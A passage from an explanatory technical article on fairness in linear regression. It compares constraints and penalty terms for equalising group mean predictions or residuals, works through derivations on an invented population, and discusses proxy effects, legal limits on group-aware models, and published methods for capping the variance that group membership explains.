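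The equivalence partly depends on the intercept. Without one, a formula could predict spending correctly on average for people with a disorder and still overpredict by $500 for everyone else. The constraint on the first group's mean residual would hold, but the residual gap would be $500. The covariance would still equal p(1 − p)R, because deriving that formula does not require an intercept.

### Which constraints need a solver

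The five-step derivation works for any single condition that is linear in the coefficients. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) uses this to obtain a unique closed-form solution for linear regression under demographic parity. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) applies it to another linear condition, a correlation-based relative of equalised odds. If the constraint is a band or a one-sided limit on one gap, the only extra step is to check whether OLS already satisfies it.

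Imposing several inequalities at once is harder because the modeller does not know in advance which will bind. The problem is then a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic error under linear constraints, and standard convex solvers handle it quickly. Zink and Rose used the convex solver CVXR for every method except OLS. CVXR lets users add new constraints and penalties, but for a single linear constraint the formula gives the same coefficients.

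When a constraint is not linear in the coefficients, the fit usually has no simple formula. Du and colleagues also derive a fit with equal average squared error in the two groups. Their expression still contains the multiplier, so a modeller has to find its value numerically, although they call the result a closed solution. The constraint is also not convex, because it sets the difference between two quadratic functions to zero. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) uses a different quadratic constraint, which caps the share of the predictions' variance that group membership explains. This cap limits the gap between the groups' mean predictions relative to the spread of the predictions, so one model can meet it while another with the same gap exceeds it.

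A constraint on whole distributions sometimes has an explicit solution too. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) derive formulas for two groups and squared error. One version limits the difference between the groups' predictions at every percentile. Its solution reduces any larger difference to the tolerance, much as the band above does for the difference in averages. However, their model is group-aware, because it adjusts each prediction by the person's rank within their group. For more groups or other measures of error, they generally use numerical methods.

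The formula for the equal-means fit also no longer applies when squared error is replaced with another loss. For yes-or-no outcomes, Ogura and Takeda use logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, and solve the constrained problem by iteration. Their constraint is still linear because it applies to the weighted sum. Two groups with equal average sums can have different average probabilities because the conversion is nonlinear.

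## How does a penalty term work, and when does it give the same model as a constraint?

A penalty puts no limit on the gap between the groups' average predictions. It adds a charge for the gap to the average squared error, and the fitted model is the one with the lowest total. The usual charge for equal means is the squared gap times a weight λ, so the model minimises

average squared error + λG².

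For balanced residuals, the penalty uses R² instead of G². A weight of zero gives OLS, and a larger weight gives a smaller gap. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) uses a family of penalties that includes this one. Calders and colleagues derived their formulas for constraints but, according to Zink and Rose, suggested penalties as a more flexible alternative because many constraints can produce degenerate solutions.

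### Deriving the penalised coefficients

The derivation closely follows the one for the constraint.

1. Write the total as the variance of y − 2c'β + β'Sβ + λ(d'β)².
2. Set the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero. Since d'β is the gap G, this gives Sβ = c − λGd.
3. Multiply by the inverse of S: β = β_OLS − λG S^-1 d.
4. Multiply by d' to get G = G_OLS − λqG, and solve for the gap:

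G = G_OLS/(1 + λq).

Step 3 is the same formula as for the constrained fit, but with λG in place of the multiplier k. The penalty therefore moves the coefficients in the same direction as the constraint, and λ determines how far.

In the invented population, q is 8/3 and the OLS gap is 12. A weight of λ = 3/8 makes λq equal to 1, which halves the gap to 6. The model becomes 4 + 2.5x1 + 0.5x2, with the coefficients on x1 and x2 down from 4 and 2. It predicts an average of 10 for A and 4 for B.

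| λ | Gap G | β1, β2 | Rise in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 12 | 4, 2 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 6 | 2.5, 0.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.125 | 3 | 1.75, −0.25 | 30.4 |
| 3.375 | 1.2 | 1.3, −0.7 | 43.7 |
| 37.125 | 0.12 | 1.03, −0.97 | 52.9 |
| No finite weight | 0 | 1, −1 | 54 |

Cutting the gap by 90% requires a λ of about 3.4, and cutting it by 99% requires a λ of about 37. After that, each tenfold cut requires a λ about ten times larger.

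The same steps work for balanced residuals. The derivative of R² moves the coefficients in the opposite direction, and the residual gap becomes R_OLS/(1 + λq). With λ = 3/8, the gap falls from 2 to 1 and the coefficients rise to (4.25, 2.25).

Moving the penalty term in step 2 to the left gives (S + λdd')β = c, where dd' is the table of all products of two entries of d. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, give a closed form of this kind for any number of groups. In the example every entry of dd' is 4, so a weight of 3/8 adds 1.5 to every entry of S. The two OLS equations become

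3.5β1 + 2.5β2 = 10 and 2.5β1 + 3.5β2 = 8,

and their solution is (2.5, 0.5), as before.

Ordinary regression software can produce this fit if the data are centered and given one artificial row. Subtracting the overall averages from the features and the outcome removes the need for an intercept. The artificial row is then added to the n real ones, with features √(nλ)·d and an outcome of 0. Its squared error is nλ(d'β)², which is the penalty on the scale of a sum over n people. For balanced residuals, the artificial outcome is √(nλ)·D instead.

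### Each weight matches one tolerance

The penalty and the constraint lead to the same models because the penalty depends on the coefficients only through the gap. Suppose a penalised model had a gap of 6, but another model with the same gap had a smaller squared error. Switching to the other model would lower the error and leave the penalty unchanged, so the first model could not have had the lowest total of error and penalty. A penalised model with a gap of 6 must therefore be the constrained fit for a target gap of 6. The same reasoning applies to any penalty that depends only on the gap, whether or not it squares the gap.

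It also reduces the problem to one unknown. With the previous section's formula for the smallest error at each gap, the modeller only has to find the G that minimises

44 + (3/8)(12 − G)² + λG².

When λ is also 3/8, the two squares have equal weight and the minimum lies halfway between 12 and 0.

To find the weight that matches a tolerance τ, set the gap equal to τ and solve:

λ = (G_OLS/τ − 1)/q.

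For a tolerance of 3, this gives λ = (4 − 1) × 3/8 = 1.125, and the coefficients are (1.75, −0.25), the same as for the tolerance band in the previous section. Any tolerance of 12 or more matches λ = 0, because OLS already satisfies it. A tolerance of zero has no matching weight. As the gap approaches zero, reducing it a little further barely lowers the squared penalty but still adds squared error at a rate of nearly 9 per point of gap. The total is therefore always lowest at a gap slightly above zero.

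A gap of 0.12 may be as good as zero in practice. The constraint formula is the better choice when exact equality is needed, because an enormous λ makes the penalty dominate the rest of S and the computer loses digits of precision.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a general version of this match for convex problems, roughly those in which any local minimum of the error or a constraint function is also its global minimum. If suitable Lagrange multipliers exist, the constrained solution also minimises the error plus the constraint functions, each weighted by its multiplier.

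Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) also note the equivalence in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, but hold that the two approaches are conceptually distinct. The user sets the maximum unfairness when using a constraint, and the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when using a penalty. A regulator who has decided that average predictions may differ by at most 3 points knows τ and doesn't need to specify a trade-off. A firm that has no particular gap in mind, but would give up some accuracy for a smaller one, is closer to knowing the penalty weight.

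Nakamoto and colleagues also point out that many existing algorithms can minimise a penalised error, whereas researchers working on constraints have often developed their own solution methods. Shi and colleagues, for instance, update their coefficients as each observation arrives, without storing earlier ones. But this convenience hardly matters for a single gap in a linear regression, where both approaches take only a few lines of algebra.

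### Absolute-value and signed penalties

A penalty of μ|G| charges the same amount for every point of gap, however small the gap already is. For a positive gap, setting the derivative of (12 − G)²/q + μG to zero gives

G = 12 − μq/2,

so each unit of μ takes 4/3 of a point off the gap. At μ = 9 the gap is exactly zero, and it stays there for any larger weight.

The 9 is the rate at which squared error rises as the last of the gap is removed, and it is twice the multiplier of 4.5 from the constraint derivation. A penalty weight of 9 or more therefore closes the gap completely. In general, the absolute-value penalty produces equal means once its weight μ reaches 2|G_OLS|/q. A weight of 1.5 is enough to balance the residuals, which OLS leaves only 2 apart.

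This makes μ easier to interpret than λ. It is the largest increase in squared error the modeller will accept to reduce the gap by one point. With μ = 4.5, the modeller stops at a gap of 6, because reducing it by another point would add more than 4.5 to the squared error.

The third shape drops the absolute value and adds μG itself. When the gap is positive, this equals the absolute-value penalty, so the two penalties give identical models up to μ = 9. When the gap is negative, the signed penalty reduces the total, and the reduction grows as the average prediction for B rises further above the average for A.

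| Weight | Gap, squared penalty | Gap, absolute-value penalty | Gap, signed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4.5 | 0.92 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.24 | 0 | −12 |

At μ = 18 the signed penalty produces the model 13 − 2x1 − 4x2. It predicts an average of 1 for A and 13 for B, which are the OLS averages with the groups swapped. Its average squared error is 260, compared with 100 for predicting 7 for everyone.

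Some published methods use signed penalties. One of the penalties that Zink and Rose tested on health spending adds a multiple of a group's average underpayment, without squaring it, and the two largest weights they tried led to large overpayments. Nakamoto and colleagues use a signed penalty in a logistic regression that predicts kidney failure, to keep the model from missing more true cases in some racial and ethnic groups than in a reference group. They acknowledge that for extremely large weights the best solution gives everyone in the reference group a probability of 0 and everyone in the other groups a probability of 1.

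They avoid such weights by drawing candidates at random and scoring each model on accuracy and fairness. But their score counts a group's disadvantage as unfairness and ignores its advantage, so reversing the disadvantage lowers the score only if it also lowers accuracy. That may be reasonable for a diagnosis in which a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, but it would be a poor way to set payments, because somebody has to fund the excess.

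Zink and Rose point out that their signed penalty also has a constrained form, which caps the average underpayment at a positive limit. When the cap binds, each limit corresponds to one weight. In the example, positive limits on G correspond to signed weights below 9. A weight of 18 corresponds to the rule "A minus B at most −12", which is not a plausible fairness requirement. A modeller who wants a one-sided penalty can penalize G only when it is positive. The gap then stops at zero, as it does with the absolute value.

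### Why a weight does not carry over between data sets

A penalty weight of λ = 3/8 halves the gap in the invented population, but the same weight can give quite a different result on another project, for several reasons.

The new data will have a different q. If the groups are equal in size but their features barely differ, q might be 0.1. A λ of 3/8 then reduces the gap by less than 4%, and halving the gap takes a λ of 10. There is also an upper limit on q, because p(1 − p)q is the share of the variation in group membership that a linear regression on the features can explain, and this share cannot exceed 1. In the example it is 2/3. With equal groups, q is therefore at most 4, so halving the gap of a group-blind model requires a λ of at least 1/4.

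Software may also sum the squared errors instead of averaging them. The sum is n times the average, so the penalty weight must be n times as large to have the same effect. Halving the gap in the example takes a weight of 375 with 1,000 people and 37,500 with 100,000. If a team keeps the weight fixed while it collects more data, the penalty's effect gradually shrinks toward zero.

Zink and Rose sum the errors, so their weights look very large. The largest weight they put on the squared residual gap was 30,000. They had 100,000 people and used fivefold cross-validation, which fits each model on four fifths of the sample, so this weight is 30,000/80,000 = 0.375 per person, which happens to equal the 3/8 in the example. It reduced their residual gap by about 36%, rather than by half as in the example, which implies a q of roughly 1.5.

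Papers also define the penalty differently. Shi and colleagues penalise the covariance between predictions and membership of each group, so their penalty depends on the group shares. For two groups, their weight is equivalent to a λ 2p²(1 − p)² times as large. With equal groups this factor is 1/8, so halving the gap in the example would take a weight of 3. If group A were only 10% of the population, the factor would be about 1/62, and the same weight would be equivalent to a λ of less than 0.05. The penalty is therefore weakest for small minorities unless the modeller raises the weight.

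At least for the squared penalty, changing units doesn't require changing λ. Recording pay in thousands of dollars instead of dollars divides both the squared error and G² by a million, so λ stays the same. The outcome's scale cancels, although Zink and Rose expect the weight on their squared penalty to be on that scale. Changing a feature from years to months divides its coefficient by 12 and multiplies its entry in d by 12, so q stays the same.

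The weight μ on an absolute-value or signed penalty depends on the units of the outcome. In the example, making the means equal requires a μ of 9 if the outcome is in dollars. Switching to cents multiplies the squared error by 10,000 but the gap by only 100, so the required μ becomes 900.

The units of the features matter once the model also has a ridge penalty, which grows with the size of the coefficients. A feature measured in months has a coefficient one twelfth as large as the same feature measured in years, so the ridge penalty shrinks it less. Berk and colleagues include a ridge penalty, and for data with numerical outcomes they first rescale every feature and the outcome to a variance of 1.

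Without a ridge term, a given value of the product λq shrinks the gap by the same proportion in any dataset. A value of 1 halves the gap, and a value of 9 cuts it by 90%. It would be more useful for papers to report λq than λ.

### Does a penalty guarantee any level of fairness?

Fitzsimons and colleagues object that a penalty discourages bias but guarantees nothing about how much remains in the trained model, and that it is hard to prove anything about the penalty's effect on the model. They raised both objections in 2018 and repeated them unchanged in the journal version a year later.

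They were criticizing "fair forests", a method that grows decision trees with a rule that makes splits separating the groups less likely to be chosen. The objection is sound for trees, because the algorithm picks one split at a time, each choice changes which splits are available later, and no formula relates the strength of the penalty to the final gap between the groups. Their own solution was to adjust a tree's leaves exactly, as described in the previous section.

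In linear regression with a squared penalty, the remaining gap is G_OLS/(1 + λq), and the modeller can compute G_OLS and q before choosing λ. The formulas for the coefficients and the rise in squared error still apply, so the effect on the model is also explicit. To guarantee a gap of at most 3 points, the modeller can calculate the λ that achieves it. Scutari and colleagues include this step in their method, which chooses the weight of a ridge penalty to meet a fairness level set by the user.

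The objection still partly holds, because λ guarantees only a proportion of the OLS gap, and only for a given q. Suppose a firm refits its pay model every year with λ = 3/8, and one year the OLS gap grows from 12 to 16 while q stays the same. The penalised gap then grows from 6 to 8, even though no one changed a setting. Constraining the gap to 6 would keep it at 6, but with more squared error.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make accountability easier. If a rule states a maximum gap, anyone can check whether the model complies, and raising the maximum is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. They write about deep learning and limit the claim to non-negotiable requirements. For soft preferences, they consider a penalty more natural.

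The accountability argument applies to linear regression too, even though the mathematical objection does not. A regulator should state the permitted gap and let firms choose how to meet it, because a rule that prescribed λ would allow a different gap at every firm.

### When the two approaches part ways

The match between weights and tolerances depends on the shape of the trade-off curve between error and gap. In the example, the curve is 44 + (3/8)(12 − G)², which gets steadily steeper as the gap G shrinks, so every point on it is the best choice for some weight. If a curve bulges upwards somewhere, no weight makes the points on the bulge the best choice.

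Ramirez and colleagues give a small example, adapted from earlier work by Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. The penalty version replaces the limit with a weight c and minimises cos x + c·sin x. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and well below the limit. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no weight gives π/6.

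Fairness measures that count people can have this problem. In *Fair and Accurate Regression*, Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) fit linear models under full demographic parity. For every possible cutoff, they compare the share of the protected group with predictions above it to the share of the whole population, and take the largest difference as their measure. As the coefficients change, this measure stays flat until someone's prediction crosses a cutoff and then jumps, so it is neither convex nor continuous. Finding the best model is NP-hard even with a single cutoff and no error term, meaning that no known method solves all such problems quickly. Deza and colleagues write out both a constrained and a penalised version and use integer programming to solve them.

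With such a measure the two versions need not agree. Say that only three models are worth considering:

| Model | Unfairness | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 50 |
| Second | 0.1 | 60 |
| Third | 0 | 64 |

A constraint of 0.1 selects the second model. Under a penalty, the second model beats the first only if λ is at least 100 and beats the third only if λ is at most 40, so no λ selects it. A modeller who tried every λ would find only 0.2 and 0, and would not learn that 0.1 was possible.

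A penalty and a constraint can sometimes give the same model even when the fairness measure is difficult. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, require a set share of each group's predictions to fall below each of a few chosen thresholds. This measure also counts people, yet they prove that the best predictor under the constraints minimises a penalised error with the right weights. Their model can use group membership to adjust each person's prediction separately, which gives it far more freedom than a weighted sum of features. Scutari and colleagues describe another exception, from Komiyama and colleagues (2018), who limit the share of the explained variance that comes from sensitive attributes. That limit is not convex in the coefficients, but the problem can be rewritten in an equivalent convex form that standard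 software solves exactly.

Penalties and constraints also differ when no model can satisfy the requirement. For example, a group-blind model cannot balance residuals when the groups have identical average features but different average outcomes. A solver given the constraint will report that there is no solution. The penalty formula instead returns the OLS coefficients for every λ because q is zero, so the residual gap does not change.

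A modeller can overlook contradictory requirements in the same way. The modeller can add λG² and λR² to the same regression even though no model can meet both criteria in the example. As λ grows, the fit approaches the gap that minimises G² + (14 − G)², which is 7. The residual gap is then also 7, so the model satisfies neither criterion, though it is still useful if the modeller wanted a compromise. Anyone who uses a penalty should always compute the gaps that remain.

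The last difference is a practical one, because modellers often try a short list of weights instead of solving for the right one. With the list 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and a tolerance of 3, a weight of 1 in the example leaves a gap of 3.27, which is just too large. The next weight, 10, reduces the gap to 0.43 but raises the average squared error by 50. The exact weight, 1.125, would have raised it by only 30, so using the coarse list instead lowers R² by 0.20.

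Ramirez and colleagues had the same problem with a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave 54% at most, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The closest weight that met the requirement gave an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% for a method that adjusts the weight during training until the constraint holds. They concede that a finer search between the two neighbouring weights might have hit the target.

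For a neural network, each extra penalty weight tried requires another full training run, and in another of their experiments the search took seven runs. A linear regression with one gap to control needs no search, because λ can be calculated from the formula.

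## What happens to the fitted coefficients?

A group-blind model can change the gap between the groups' average predictions only by changing the coefficients on its features, whereas a group-aware model can do so by changing only the coefficient on the group indicator. Five fits to the invented population show the difference.

| Fit | Intercept | x1 | x2 | a | Gap G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, OLS | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 12 |
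| Group-blind, equal means | 7 | 1 | −1 | – | 0 |
| Group-blind, balanced residuals | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | – | 14 |
| Group-aware, OLS | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Group-aware, equal means | 7 | 3 | 1 | −8 | 0 |

A sixth row would repeat the fourth, because group-aware OLS already balances the residuals.

### How a coefficient changes sign

As derived earlier, a constraint or penalty on the gap adds or subtracts a multiple of the best linear predictor of membership in A. Equal means subtracts it, which lowers each coefficient by 3, while balanced residuals adds it, which raises each by 0.5. Features that act as proxies for membership in A therefore lose weight under equal means and gain weight under balanced residuals. Under equal means, the coefficient on x2 falls from 2 to −1, while the coefficient on x1 is large enough to stay positive.

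Under a squared penalty this happens gradually. For any prediction gap G, the best group-blind coefficients are

β1 = G/4 + 1 and β2 = G/4 − 1.

As λ grows from zero, the coefficient on x2 falls from 2 and reaches zero at λ = 0.75, where the model is 5 + 2x1 and the gap is 4. Any further increase in λ makes the coefficient negative, and it approaches −1 as λ continues to grow.

Some reversal was unavoidable because group A averages 2 higher on both features. Equal means require 2β1 + 2β2 = 0, so one coefficient must be negative unless both are zero. The same is true with fifty features if one group averages higher on all of them.

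A modeller cannot tell which way a feature's coefficient will move from the gap in that feature alone. Suppose that two features have variance 1 and covariance 0.5 within each group, and that only the first has a higher average in A. Equal means then lowers the first coefficient and raises the second by half as much, even though the second feature has the same average in both groups. Because the features are correlated, a high value of the second suggests that a high value of the first is ordinary variation rather than a sign of membership in A, so the best predictor of membership gives the second feature a negative weight.

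### Why the slopes stay the same in a group-aware model

The proof uses the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which takes its name from econometric papers published in 1933 and 1963. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that the coefficient on x1 in a regression with several predictors equals the coefficient from regressing the outcome on only the residual of x1, which is what remains of x1 after regressing it on the other predictors. The coefficient stays the same if the outcome is also replaced with its residual. The theorem is a fact of linear algebra, as *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) stresses, so it needs no assumptions about how the data arose.

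It helps to regress each feature on the group indicator. The fitted value is the average in the person's own group, and the residual u is the person's value minus that average. If x1 averages 2 in A and 0 in B, a member of A with x1 = 3 and a member of B with x1 = 1 both have u1 = 1.

1. Write each feature as its group average plus u. The model β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 + αa then becomes a constant plus β1u1 + β2u2 + (α + d'β)a. The coefficient on a in this version, α + d'β, is the prediction gap G.
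2. Each u averages zero in both groups, so it is uncorrelated with a. The average squared error therefore splits into one part that depends only on the slopes β1 and β2, and another, p(1 − p)(D − G)², that depends only on the gap. In the example, the total is 41 + (β1 − 3)² + (β2 − 1)² + (14 − G)²/4.
3. Set G to zero. The last term becomes 49, whatever the slopes are, so the best slopes are still 3 and 1.
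4. Solve for the original coefficient on the indicator: α = G − d'β = 0 − 8 = −8. The intercept rises from 0 to 7 to keep the overall average at 7.

A squared penalty λG² also depends only on the gap, so the slopes stay at 3 and 1 for every λ. Only the indicator's coefficient and the intercept change, and the gap becomes 14/(1 + 4λ).

The error formula in step 2 also applies to group-blind models, but in those models G must equal 2β1 + 2β2, so closing the gap requires moving away from the best slopes. Changing the slopes from (3, 1) to (1, −1) adds 8 to the average squared error, which is why the error under equal means is 98 in the group-blind model and 90 in the group-aware one.

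The two kinds of model coincide when the gap is 8. The indicator's coefficient is then zero, and both give 3 + 3x1 + x2.

### What the altered coefficients can mean

*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes an OLS coefficient as the "impact" (its quotation marks) of a variable after adjusting for the others. Even this cautious reading does not apply to a coefficient fitted under a fairness condition. In the pay version of the example, x2 is a manager's rating, and one more point of rating goes with one more point of pay among people of the same group and experience. The group-blind model with equal means subtracts a point of predicted pay for each extra point of rating. Among members of B with x1 = 0, those rated 2 earn 2 on average and those rated 0 earn 0, but the model predicts 5 and 7, respectively.

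The rating's coefficient of −1 is the value that best offsets the gap created by the rest of the model, so it doesn't show whether good ratings lower pay. The group-blind OLS coefficient of 2 isn't the rating's effect either, since half of it comes from the rating acting as a proxy for group. The group-aware slopes match the true effects here only because the noise is unrelated to the features, which isn't guaranteed in real data.

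The reversed order within group B is an example of what Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call within-class discrimination. They simulated an employer who had hired on work experience alone, with men averaging 11 years and women 5. They then trained a group-blind classifier to hire men and women at nearly equal rates, which it did by giving weight to hair length. Compared with the unconstrained model, some short-haired women lost offers and some long-haired men gained them.

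Lipton and colleagues add that such methods reward a modeller for supplying features that predict only the group. Suppose hair length is added to the pay example as a third feature, scaled so that A again averages 2 higher and the variance within each group is 1. Within a group, it is unrelated to pay or the other features. The group-blind coefficients under equal means become 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33, so hair length has a larger weight in absolute value than the manager's rating. The average squared error falls from 98 to 95.3. With enough such features, it would approach 90, the group-aware model's error, because together they would reveal each person's group.

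Coefficients also give people reasons to change their behaviour. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes an admissions model that reaches parity by favouring sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, so that human-computer interaction, for example, counts for more than machine learning. A woman who wants to work on machine learning then does worse, and the model encourages future applicants to stay in fields where women are already well represented.

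*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) gives one way to detect these weights. It defines a component of a model as the weighted sum with each term kept, shrunk or dropped. A component is a proxy if it has a high squared correlation with the group and a large variance relative to that of the predictions. In the equal-means model 7 + x1 − x2, the predictions have zero correlation with the group, but the component x1 has a squared correlation of 0.5 with membership and as much variance as the predictions. The model contains two strong proxies that cancel on average, but not for a person who is high on one feature and low on the other.

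By this test, the group-aware fit looks even worse. Its component −8a is perfectly correlated with the group and has 1.6 times the variance of the predictions. Yet the fit keeps the slopes of 3 and 1, so it ranks people within each group as well as a linear model on these features can. A modeller who objects to ranking people by irrelevant traits should therefore prefer the group-aware fit, but one who objects to different predictions for people with identical features should reject it.

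### Why law or policy may rule out the group-aware fit

The group-aware model with equal means predicts 8 points less for a member of A than for a member of B with the same features. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids disparate treatment, meaning employment decisions based explicitly on protected characteristics such as race and sex. Outside employment, many settings also prohibit race, gender and age as factors in models that assign prices or eligibility, as Pope and Sydnor (2011) note in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. University admissions have also become stricter. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* recounts the Supreme Court's ruling against race-based programmes that "unavoidably employ race in a negative manner".

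Removing the group indicator from the formula may not be enough to avoid disparate treatment, which also covers intentional discrimination through proxies. Literacy tests for voters are the classic example. If the features completely reveal group membership, a group-blind model can reproduce any group-aware one, and Lipton and colleagues argue that it should then be no less legally suspect. They grant that using group labels only in training resembles designing a fair test in advance, which is consistent with the Supreme Court's decision in Ricci v. DeStefano.

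Equal averages do not guarantee legal protection either. According to Yeom and colleagues, the Supreme Court has held that parity between groups is not a complete defence against a claim of disparate impact, the doctrine behind the Griggs ruling. They add that enforcing parity without asking whether a difference is justified may count as intentional discrimination.

A different policy is to remove proxy effects and accept whatever gap remains. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list among their proposals a requirement that firms use models which isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables. Pope and Sydnor propose a method that removes proxy effects and predicts better than a ban on the contentious variables. In the example, a modeller could fit the group-aware OLS model and then enter the average value of a, 1/2, for everyone. This gives 3 + 3x1 + x2, with its gap of 8. Nobody's prediction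 depends on their group, and neither feature carries extra weight as a stand-in for it.

### A cap on the variance that the group explains

Equal means allows no gap, and a tolerance on the gap works only for comparing two groups. In *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018) wanted a measure that also handles several sensitive attributes at once, including numerical ones such as age. As in the proof above, they first regress every feature on the sensitive attributes and keep the residuals u. They then predict the outcome from the attributes and the residuals. These two parts of the prediction are uncorrelated, so the variance of the predictions is the sum of their variances. The user then caps the share of this variance that comes from the sensitive attributes.

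With a single group indicator, that share in the example is

(G²/4) / (G²/4 + β1² + β2²).

For group-aware OLS it is 49/59, or 0.83. A cap of 0 forces the gap to zero and gives the group-aware fit with equal means. Software that works with residuals reports the indicator's coefficient as 0 in this fit, but the same model has a coefficient of −8 on the original features.

The model still needs each new person's group, even when the cap is 0, because u is the distance from the group's own average. Scutari (2023), in *fairml*, mentions this as a reason to choose a group-blind method where nobody can collect the attribute. When the attribute is missing from the data altogether, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* applies the same cap to an estimate of it. The residuals are then uncorrelated with the estimate, but not necessarily with the true group.

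A cap of 0 guarantees only equal group averages, the weak form of statistical parity (also called demographic parity). The usual description suggests a stronger guarantee, and Scutari, Panero and Proissl equate the cap with statistical parity itself.

For caps between 0 and 1, the problem is non-convex because the average of two permitted models may not be permitted. With a cap of 0.5 and a gap of 6, slopes of (3, 1) satisfy the cap, because the group's share is 9/19, and so do slopes of (−3, −1). The average of the two models has slopes of zero and the same gap, so the group explains all the variance in its predictions. Komiyama and colleagues tried two reformulations to get around this. The first always finds the smallest possible error but not always the coefficients that produce it, so they used the second, which recovers both.

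### The same cap with a ridge penalty

Scutari and colleagues keep the residuals and the cap but choose the coefficients differently. They add a ridge penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients of the sensitive attributes, and leave the other coefficients unpenalized.

1. Regress the features on the sensitive attributes and keep the residuals u.
2. Fit the slopes on u by OLS. These are final.
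3. Fit the coefficients on the sensitive attributes by OLS. If the cap already holds, stop.
4. Otherwise, increase the ridge penalty on those coefficients until their share of the variance equals the cap.

The last step is a search over a single number. With one group indicator, no search is needed, because the coefficient on a is the prediction gap G in this version of the model. The ridge penalty is then the squared penalty λG² applied to a group-aware model, and the cap r determines the gap through G²/4 = 10r/(1 − r), where 10 is the variance that the slopes (3, 1) contribute.

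The two methods agree when the cap is 0 and when it is too loose to matter. In between, their coefficients behave very differently.

| Cap | Komiyama and colleagues: x1, x2 | G | Scutari and colleagues: x1, x2 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 or more | 3, 1 | 14 | 3, 1 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 4.82, 1.61 | 10.2 | 3, 1 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 5.06, 1.69 | 5.3 | 3, 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.30, 1.43 | 2.1 | 3, 1 | 1.5 |
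| 0 | 3, 1 | 0 | 3, 1 | 0 |

The cap limits the group's share, and a model can lower that share by shrinking the group's part or by enlarging the rest. The solution of Komiyama and colleagues does both. As the cap tightens, the slopes on x1 and x2 first grow to about 1.7 times their OLS values, at a cap of about 0.3, and then shrink back. Scutari and colleagues observed the same pattern in simulated data with three features and three sensitive attributes, while the slopes from their own method stayed constant. They consider constant slopes easier to interpret. This seems right, because a slope of 5.06 on experience exaggerates its effect on pay and so makes the group look less important by comparison. Their slopes stay constant only in linear regression, however, and change with the cap in logistic regression.

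Which method is more accurate depends on what the comparison holds fixed. At a cap of 0.5, the average squared error is 48.4 for Komiyama and colleagues' method and 55.7 for the ridge version, but their method also leaves a larger gap between the groups' average predictions, 10.2 against 6.3. A ridge fit with a gap of 10.2 would have an error of 44.7, because slopes of (3, 1) give the lowest error for any given gap. Someone who cares about the gap should compare models with the same gap, and in the two-group case the ridge version is then never less accurate.

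### Results on real data

Scutari and colleagues compared the methods at seven caps from 0 to 0.5, repeating tenfold cross-validation 50 times. They give the number of data sets as six in their abstract but name seven in the published experiments. They used five for linear regression, then two others and one of the five again for logistic regression. The five cover crime rates in US communities, reoffending in Florida (the COMPAS data), incomes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, grades of law students and German credit records.

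At every cap above 0, the ridge version predicted held-out data more accurately than the method of Komiyama and colleagues on all five data sets, though the difference was negligible for crime and credit. At a cap of 0, the two methods fit the same model.

This result is odd because the comparison held the cap fixed, and the exact solution cannot have a larger error on the training data than a ridge fit that satisfies the same cap. Yet it did, on incomes, law grades and credit at every positive cap, and on COMPAS at caps above 0.05. Scutari and colleagues explain that the optimality proof assumes a binding cap and sensitive attributes that do not nearly duplicate one another, and that the data sets broke these assumptions. So the experiments are good evidence that the ridge version is numerically more robust, but weaker evidence that its fixed slopes predict better than a correctly solved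 version of the original problem.

They also found a flaw in the experiments of Komiyama and colleagues, who used ridge regression instead of OLS to remove the sensitive attributes from the features. Ridge residuals keep some correlation with the attributes, so the cap no longer limits exactly what it should. In the simulated data, the error in the share was 3 to 5% at the tightest caps and up to 16% at a cap of 0.10.

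The third method in the comparison, from Zafar and colleagues, is group-blind. It limits the covariance between the predictions and each sensitive attribute, which for a single group indicator is the same as a tolerance band on G. With the cap near 0, its error was far higher than the other two methods', and at 0 it predicted the same value for everybody. The constraint as Scutari and colleagues write it only requires the weighted covariances to add up to zero, which is weaker than their claim that it leaves only features uncorrelated with every sensitive attribute. In the example it permits x1 − x2, although both features are correlated with the group. On the crime data, which has 101 predictors and two sensitive attributes, it should rule out only two of 101 directions. The constant predictions therefore probably come from the way the model was fitted, and the experiment overstates how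 much accuracy a group-blind model has to lose. The example shows that it does have to lose some, because it must distort its slopes to close the gap.

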